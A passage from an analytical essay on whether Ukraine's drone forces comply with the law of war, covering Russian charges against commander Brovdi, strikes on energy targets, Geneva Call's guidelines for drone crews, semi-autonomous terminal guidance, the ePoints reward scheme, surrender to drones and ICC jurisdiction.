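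Russia holds the debris from the Starobelsk college attack. Russia's human rights commissioner, Yana Lantratova, says the UN human rights office (OHCHR) asked for details of the weapons, the timing and the sequence of strikes (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, a Russian government newspaper, 2026). These details could show whether the drones were flying to set coordinates or someone was steering them. In October 2026 Alexander Bastrykin, head of Russia's Investigative Committee, said two of the drones had used Starlink, according to *Starlink-Run Ukrainian Drones Behind Fatal Starobelsk College Attack* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If he is right, the operators may have had live video and a chance to call off later strikes after seeing people run out.

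At the Security Council, France called for an independent inquiry, according to The Moscow Times' *Everything We Know About the Deadly Ukrainian Strike in Occupied Luhansk* (2026). The Ukrainian journalist Nataliya Gumenyuk told Euromaidan Press that the armed forces might change how they assess targets but would probably not announce the change. The Conflict Intelligence Team expects Ukraine not to investigate.

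### Russia's accusations against Brovdi

A Moscow court ordered the arrest in absentia of Brovdi and Andriy Klymenko, commander of the USF's Magyar's Birds brigade, over the Starobilsk strike, according to UNN's *A Moscow court has arrested the commander*. The General Staff's statement, as news outlets quote it, does not name the unit that carried out the strike. The deaths are well established, and Ukraine accepts that it attacked targets in the area, but the link to the USF depends on Russia's claims.

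To hold a commander criminally responsible, a prosecutor would have to show that he ordered the crime, or that he knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. Russia has treated the cases as terrorism, which draws attention away from whether there was a military objective, the main question under the law of war.

Russian investigators say Ukrainian drones hit a café and a hotel in Khorly, in occupied Kherson region, on the night of 1 January 2026, killing 29 people and injuring at least 60. They have charged Brovdi, the drone brigade commander Andriy Dzyany, and Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's presidential office. The Ukrainian news site Most takes both the charges and the toll from Kremlin-controlled media and reports no evidence for Brovdi's role. If the toll is right, the legal questions are who was in the buildings and what the planners knew about those people.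 Soldiers celebrating in a hotel are lawful targets, but the staff and civilian guests are not.

The June 2026 drone attack on a Belarusian bus in Russia's Bryansk region has an even weaker connection to the branch. The Investigative Committee says that Brovdi and the head of military intelligence, Oleh Ivashchenko, provided targeting and ordered attacks on civilian vehicles. But the three men it accuses of carrying out the attack belong to two border guard units and a naval special operations centre. If this is correct, Brovdi's guilt would depend on an order to men outside his branch. The committee offered no evidence of such an order, as Reform.news' *Russia's Investigative Committee Accuses Ukrainian Drone Forces Commander* notes.

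Russia also issued a warrant for Brovdi in December 2025 over the death of Anna Prokofieva, a war correspondent for the state-aligned Channel One, on 26 March that year. Hodunova reports in *Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces commander hits back at Russia's international arrest warrant* that he answered with a line from Mikhail Bulgakov's novel *The Master and Margarita*: "Annushka has already spilled the oil". The quotation is a cruel joke on Prokofieva's first name, but it is not a confession. Journalists are civilians under Article 79 of Additional Protocol I, so deliberately targeting Prokofieva would have been a crime, but killing her in a lawful attack on nearby soldiers might not have been. Brovdi took command of the USF in June 2025, after her death, so the charge cannot concern his leadership of the branch.

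### Refineries, pipelines and power stations

The branch openly claims some of its long-range strikes. According to Hodunova, Brovdi confirmed that the USF had hit the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil to Hungary and other countries, and Hungary banned him from entering in August 2025. The dispute in this case is over whether the pipeline was a military objective.

A refinery that makes diesel for tanks contributes to military action fairly directly, and disabling it can offer a definite military advantage. The argument is harder to make for an export pipeline, whose main contribution to the war is money. The United States holds that objects which sustain a war effort economically can be military objectives. Many lawyers reject this, because almost any profitable industry would then qualify. President Zelenskyy made a narrower case for a strike on the Metafrax chemical plant in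 Perm region. According to DW, he said the plant supplies dozens of factories that make military goods, including explosives and missile engines.

The Conflict Intelligence Team wrote in May 2026 that strikes on refineries had not caused a diesel shortage for Russian forces. This does not make the earlier strikes unlawful, because planners have to judge the military advantage before they strike. But if many strikes fail to reduce the army's supply, planners have less reason to expect that the next one will. Ukraine could answer that repairs and air defence use up Russian resources, or that the shortage will come later.

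Electricity runs hospitals and water pumps, so an attack on a power station can harm many people far from it. In June 2026, at least 12 Ukrainian attacks on power facilities in occupied Crimea caused outages, according to OHCHR's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — June 2026* (2026). Even if the grid powers Russian air defences, as Brovdi claims, each attack would have to be proportionate.

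OHCHR went further in its assessment of the previous winter. The executive summary of its *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026) describes Russia's systematic attacks on Ukrainian power and heating, then Ukrainian attacks on electricity and heating infrastructure in Russia's Belgorod region. The next paragraph states that "the attacks on energy infrastructure" appear to have violated fundamental principles of the law of war, which seems to cover both armies. The scale of their attacks was very different. Russia carried out at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and 74 on heating between October 2025 and March 2026, according to OHCHR's press release *UN report details increase in civilian deaths amid systematic strikes* (2026). For Ukraine, the press release mentions an attack on one power plant in Belgorod region and cites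 Russian authorities for the resulting outages. The executive summary attributes the Belgorod attacks to "Ukrainian armed forces" without naming a unit or a weapon, so it does not establish that the USF took part.

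## How does Ukraine apply the law to its own drone crews, and what does automation change?

Two lawyers from the USF Command helped write guidelines on the law of war for Ukrainian drone crews. Volodymyr Lubianychenko heads the command's legal department and Oleksandr Pryzenko is one of its officers. They worked with two academics, Oksana Senatorova and Iurii Usmanov. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation that trains soldiers and armed groups in the law of war, published the guidelines in 2025.

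Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues* is only "recommended for study and application" by all of Ukraine's defence forces, whereas the instruction on applying the law of war that the defence ministry approved in Order No. 164 of 2017 is official. This difference matters less because many of the guidelines repeat treaty rules that bind crews anyway, and a commander can order crews to follow the rest.

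### The guidelines in practice

In the invented case of the grey car, the crew should, where feasible, use at least two independent sources to confirm that the car is a lawful target. One source could be live video and the other an intercepted radio message about the car. Videos from two drones at different angles would hardly count as independent, since both would show the same two men in the same ambiguous clothes.

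If the crew is in doubt, it must suspend the attack until it has verified the target. It must also identify the target again during the flight, and cancel or suspend the attack if any doubt arises about the target's status or the presence of civilians. Taken literally, the requirement about civilians is stricter than the treaty, which allows an attack near civilians if the expected harm is not excessive.

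The checklist at the end of Geneva Call's guidelines doesn't separate the points that a commander may waive from those that the law makes compulsory. It forbids a launch until the crew has confirmed every point "or a superior commander's authorisation is obtained". A commander can reasonably waive a second source when none is available, but cannot lawfully authorise an attack on someone who may well be a farmer.

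The guidelines also contain two versions of the proportionality rule. One passage requires crews to ensure that the military advantage "outweighs" the expected civilian harm, while the next forbids "excessive" harm, which is the treaty's word. If planners expected slightly more harm than advantage, the first test would rule out the attack, but the treaty might not. The difference will seldom decide a case, because nobody can compare a radar with a farmer's life that precisely. It could still confuse an investigation, because a crew might fail the first test without having broken the law.

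For each mission, crews should log the date, place, military objective, munition, result and legal justification for the target. This log would be valuable evidence, because a video in DELTA, the armed forces' information system, shows what a drone struck but not why the crew thought the target lawful. Crews should also check for civilian casualties afterwards and report suspected violations. DELTA already includes a digital map of cultural heritage sites, which planners can consult. The guidelines mention no similar map of schools and dormitories, though one would have been more useful to whoever planned the Starobilsk strike.

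Geneva Call distributed the guidelines to units and added them to training courses. It estimates in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that they reached 8,950 people that year, but does not say how many serve in the USF. It also reports that commanders have recalled and applied the rules in operations, but it is judging its own programme and acknowledges that fighting limits its monitoring. Some commanders were reluctant to release their men for training.

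Ukraine has a practical reason to take the training seriously, apart from the law. A defence ministry lawyer described a report on how Ukraine implements the law of war as a way to show partners that the country can be trusted with weapons, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Delivery of humanitarian aid by drone and evacuation of civilians*. The same motive could also discourage the army from publicising its own violations, because a good reputation depends partly on what becomes public.

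### When software finishes the attack

Jamming is the main reason to give a short-range drone software of its own. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, describes semi-autonomous drones that need a person to choose the target but can complete the strike under jamming. An attack on the grey car might go like this:

1. The operator flies towards the car by live video, decides that it is a lawful target and marks it on the screen.
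2. Software on the drone stores the appearance of the marked area, looks for the closest match in each new video frame, and steers towards it.
3. When the drone is 400 metres away, a jammer or a row of trees cuts the radio link, and the operator's screen goes blank.
4. The drone flies on and explodes on whatever the software is tracking.

At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 400 metres to its target in about 14 seconds. If the link fails two kilometres from the target, the drone flies without operator control for more than a minute.

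Distinction can fail because the software matches shapes and colours and cannot identify who is in a car. If the car passes behind a barn and a similar one comes out, the drone may follow the wrong one. The operator may also have marked the car too early. A crew that expects jamming has a reason to lock on from far away, when the car is a few dots on the screen and nobody can see who is inside.

The operator's judgement about proportionality also goes out of date between the lock and the strike. A car that was alone on the road at the moment of the lock may be next to a bus when the drone arrives. If a child gets out of the car, the crew can neither see the child nor stop the drone. The duty to cancel an attack applies when it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful, but a crew with a blank screen cannot see that it has become unlawful. The operator therefore has to take more care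 before locking on, as planners do before they send a long-range drone to set coordinates.

This does not make such drones unlawful in themselves, since a gunner cannot call back a shell either. But an ordinary short-range drone usually misses when it loses its link, and the software turns some of those misses into hits. Most of those hits will presumably be on the soldiers and vehicles the crew intended to strike, but some will be on targets the crew would have spared at the last moment.

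Fibre-optic cable prevents jamming while still letting the pilot divert the drone. If a fibre-optic drone and an automated one can both reach the target, the crew's duty to choose means that reduce civilian harm favours the fibre-optic drone, at least where civilians may be nearby.

### A gap in the definition

Geneva Call's guidelines require meaningful human control over autonomous systems. People must keep real power over which target a drone strikes and when, and be able to stop the attack. Crews should use these systems only where they know how many civilians are present and can watch continuously and intervene. A system that loses its link should return, shut down or neutralise itself.

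A drone that finishes its attack after losing the link does the opposite, but it probably falls outside these rules. The guidelines define an autonomous system as one that, once activated by a person, can itself detect, identify, select and engage targets. The Ukrainian version from December 2025 has the same definition. In semi-autonomous targeting, the operator detects, identifies and selects the target, and the software only completes the engagement. The drone also would not clearly count as an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross's description, which covers drones that select and strike targets without human intervention, according to Swissinfo's *How Ukraine’s army is learning to protect civilians*. States have not agreed on a common definition, according to UNRIC's *Library Backgrounder Drones*.

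A drone that counted as semi-autonomous at launch can also become autonomous during the flight. If the software loses track of the grey car and searches for another vehicle that looks like it, the software has chosen the second target. The drone then meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, although nobody intended it to.

Some of the guidelines apply anyway. The checklist requires human control over "all autonomous functions", and crews must activate an emergency termination mode before launch. A crew that followed these rules strictly would set the drone to abort when it lost the link, which would make the software of little use against jamming. The guidelines do not resolve this conflict. A sensible compromise might allow the drone to continue for a few seconds towards an isolated tank, but not towards a car entering a village.

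The legal review of new weapons is another weak point. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires Ukraine to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances, but the guidelines merely recommend a review, and only for autonomous systems. For a drone with tracking software, a useful review would test how often the software switches to the wrong object after losing sight of the target. An update that changes how the software finds targets may need another review, which is difficult for an army whose suppliers alter their products every few weeks.

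### What Ukrainian units use

Very little is public about which USF crews use such software. In Reuters' *NATO armies unprepared for drone wars, Ukraine commander warns* (2025), Colonel Sukharevskyi, then the branch's commander, spoke of Ukraine using artificial intelligence, but this does not show which units had it or what it did. By May 2026 Ukrainian forces were using AI-assisted interceptor drones with success rates of up to 95%, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Interceptors attack other drones, so a mistake is less likely to kill a civilian than one in an attack on a car, though debris can fall on people.

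The same article, from a state-backed Ukrainian outlet, reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. The ministry may have issued operating rules without a broader policy, but it is not clear how its rules apply to a drone that has lost its link. The operator of such a drone cannot verify the target in the final seconds, so they would have to verify it before the drone locks on.

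One Ukrainian manufacturer says its drones have already killed people without human control. Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that ten quadcopters attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 in what the company called "Terminator Mode", with no video feed or link to an operator. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck, UNITED24 Media reports. Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence. The company has not repeated the trial, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, and nothing in these accounts connects it to the USF.

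Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill everything they saw in the chosen area. Such an attack could comply with the principle of distinction only if the crew had established that no civilians were there, and it would also endanger medics and wounded soldiers. The crew might have been able to rule out the presence of civilians near Bakhmut, which the fighting had largely emptied, but could hardly do so in a village behind the front.

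### Accuracy and judgement

The best argument for automation is that a drone that reaches its chosen target is safer than one diverted into a house by jamming. The International Bar Association's *Drones* notes that short-range drones are already accurate enough to fly through open windows. Software could make them more accurate, and it does not get tired or frightened. It might also be programmed to turn away from a red cross or a school bus, but its developers would have to want this and test it.

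However, accuracy helps civilians only if the crew has chosen the right target, and the pilots in Kherson were also accurate. According to Swissinfo, the UN human rights office wrote in April 2025 that improvements in targeting might have made strikes more precise but "have not increased protection of civilians".

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, thinks that keeping a human in the loop is an illusion. He told UNITED24 Media that operators come under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority, and that it changes nothing when an operator disagrees with the machine and turns out to be right. The pressure is plausible, particularly if software suggests dozens of targets an hour and a crew gains nothing by rejecting them. But the last claim is too strong, because an operator who overrules the software can save civilians' lives. Human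 control can be worth having even if operators often fail to use it, and an army can strengthen it by giving crews time to review targets and checking how often they reject them.

Automation also complicates accountability. An article in Small Wars Journal raises the question of whether the programmer, the commander or the government is responsible when a machine selects and kills someone. State responsibility is fairly simple, because Ukraine is responsible for what its armed forces do with their weapons, whether or not software was steering. Criminal responsibility is harder to assign. If the tracker jumps from an army truck to a civilian van, the operator did not intend to attack the van, and the programmer probably did not either. A commander who kept using the drone after learning that this happened often would be a better candidate for prosecution.

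Automation would also leave investigators with less evidence of intent. In Kherson, the best such evidence was video from the attacking drone that showed no lost-signal warning. If the link fails before impact, the operator's recording ends too early, and the explosion may destroy any copy on the drone. Small corrections just before impact are also weaker evidence that a pilot was in control, because tracking software makes them too. Crews could preserve some of the evidence by saving the image of the target when the software locks on.

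The growing number of attacks makes these problems worse. Just Security's *Drones are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* (2025) argues that there are already so many attacks that harm is difficult to investigate. If software lets each crew fly more missions, even a low error rate can leave more victims than investigators can follow up on.

### Points for confirmed hits

Screens at Brovdi's command post show scoreboards of destroyed targets, which staff update after each confirmed strike, according to eNCA's *Art, maths and killing* (2026). The government runs a separate scheme, ePoints, for drone units from several branches. Units submit video of their hits, receive points for those that reviewers confirm, and exchange the points for drones and other equipment. Magyar's Birds, the USF brigade Brovdi founded, has been among the highest scorers.

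The government has changed the point values several times to steer crews towards the targets it most wants hit. In 2025 a unit reportedly received more points for killing a soldier than for wounding one, and about ten times as many for helping to capture a soldier as for killing one. Mykhailo Fedorov, who introduced the scheme as minister for digital transformation, has defended it as a way to supply the units that make the best use of drones and to learn what works. There is a serious case for the scheme, since Ukraine is short of soldiers and money, and most armies reward success in some way.

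The scheme's legal danger is in doubtful cases, where points, like Brovdi's quota for enemy personnel, give a crew a reason to stop checking a target too soon. If a kill is worth more than a wound, a crew also has a reason to strike an injured man again. Points for captures give crews a reason to spare enemy soldiers, at least when a capture is possible. Critics also object that the scheme makes killing resemble a video game, which is unpleasant but does not in itself violate the law of war.

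Verification could correct some of this. Commander-in-chief Oleksandr Syrskyi says that every confirmed strike must be verified, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Combat Drone Effectiveness Jumps*. Reviewers already watch the footage, so they could refuse points for a doubtful target and refer the video to a lawyer. It is not publicly known whether they do.

### The wounded and the surrendering

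Soldiers are protected from attack if they clearly express an intention to surrender, or if wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape (Article 41). Running away is not surrender, so the videos eNCA describes, of Ukrainian drones hunting Russian soldiers as they flee through fields and forests, don't by themselves show a violation. A wounded soldier who is still firing is also a lawful target, but a crew that strikes a helpless one to make sure he dies commits a war crime.

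Brovdi has published some of these videos with cartoonish music and mocking captions, which experts told the news agency AFP raised questions about potential war crimes. The soldiers shown were lawful targets when the drones struck, but mocking them after death could still be a crime, because the war crime of outrages upon personal dignity can also cover the dead. The Commission of Inquiry applied this crime to Russian videos of dying civilians, and the Ukrainian videos deserve scrutiny under the same rule.

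A soldier can surrender to a drone, and Ukraine has published instructions for Russians who want to. The soldier puts down his weapon, raises his hands, faces the camera and follows the drone towards Ukrainian positions. If it leaves because its battery is low, he should wait for another. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, which is not part of the USF, said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots.

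A drone cannot take anyone prisoner. The United States holds that a surrender counts only if the other side can feasibly accept it. Article 41 contains no such condition, so the safer reading is that a Ukrainian crew must hold fire even if no infantry can reach the surrendering soldier. If he picks up his rifle again, he loses the protection.

Under Geneva Call's guidelines, crews should use their drones, where feasible, to give instructions for a safe surrender. They should also make "every effort" to avoid attacking people who want to surrender. That standard is weaker than the law, which requires an operator who sees raised hands to stop the attack.

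Software can take away the operator's choice to spare someone who surrenders. If a drone loses its link and software guides it the rest of the way, it will keep flying towards a man who drops his rifle in the last ten seconds. Autonomous weapons are even more worrying because they may not reliably recognise a surrender, as Aurélie Lachant of the Red Cross told Swissinfo. A person can understand that a white T-shirt on a stick signals surrender, even if they have never seen one used that way.

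### Who would investigate a Ukrainian crew?

Ukraine's prosecutors and courts have the first responsibility for applying the law of war to Ukrainian drone crews. Article 438 of the Criminal Code covers war crimes, and Ukrainian commanders must report suspected violations. Prosecutors have used the article overwhelmingly against Russians, and there appears to be no publicly known trial of a Ukrainian drone crew for an unlawful strike. This could mean that violations are rare, that military investigators deal with them in private, or that nobody is looking for them.

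Ukraine has the means to investigate its own drone crews. It records their video centrally, which Geneva Call's security officer Harald Mundt told Swissinfo makes it easier to hold pilots to account. In July 2026 prosecutors and the military police attended the launch of a guide to handling battlefield evidence, according to the Ukrainian Legal Advisory Group's *Guide “Using Battlefield Evidence in Atrocity Crime Cases” was presented in Kyiv* (2026). Prosecutors could use the same methods in a case against a Ukrainian crew, but only if commanders hand over their own units' footage.

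Prosecution by the International Criminal Court is less likely. The court acts only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. Article 124 of the Rome Statute also lets a new member exclude war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory from the court's jurisdiction for seven years. Ukraine's declaration under the article is meant to exclude war crimes by Ukrainians until the start of 2032. It covers only nationals, because excluding Ukraine's territory would have protected Russians too. Ukraine can withdraw the declaration at any time.

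Apart from the dispute over Ukraine's earlier acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, some lawyers doubt that a state may choose only half of the exclusion. The judges would have to settle both points. Even if the declaration is fully valid, it does not cover crimes against humanity or genocide. The drone guidelines tell crews that Ukraine belongs to the court but do not mention the declaration. Leaving it out may be for the best, because Ukrainian law still applies to the crews.

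### The talks in Geneva

In August 2026 the United Nations and the Red Cross jointly called for binding rules on autonomous weapons. They said a November conference in Geneva offered "the clearest path available", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). At the conference, governments decided to start drafting rules. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. The convention under which governments are negotiating works by consensus, so either country could block a treaty.

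A treaty might still do little about the drones in the grey car example. If negotiators define an autonomous weapon as one that selects its own targets, a drone that only completes an attack on a target its crew chose will remain under existing law. A rule on how long a drone may keep flying after it loses its link could matter more for Ukrainian crews, and Ukraine could adopt one without waiting for the Geneva negotiations.
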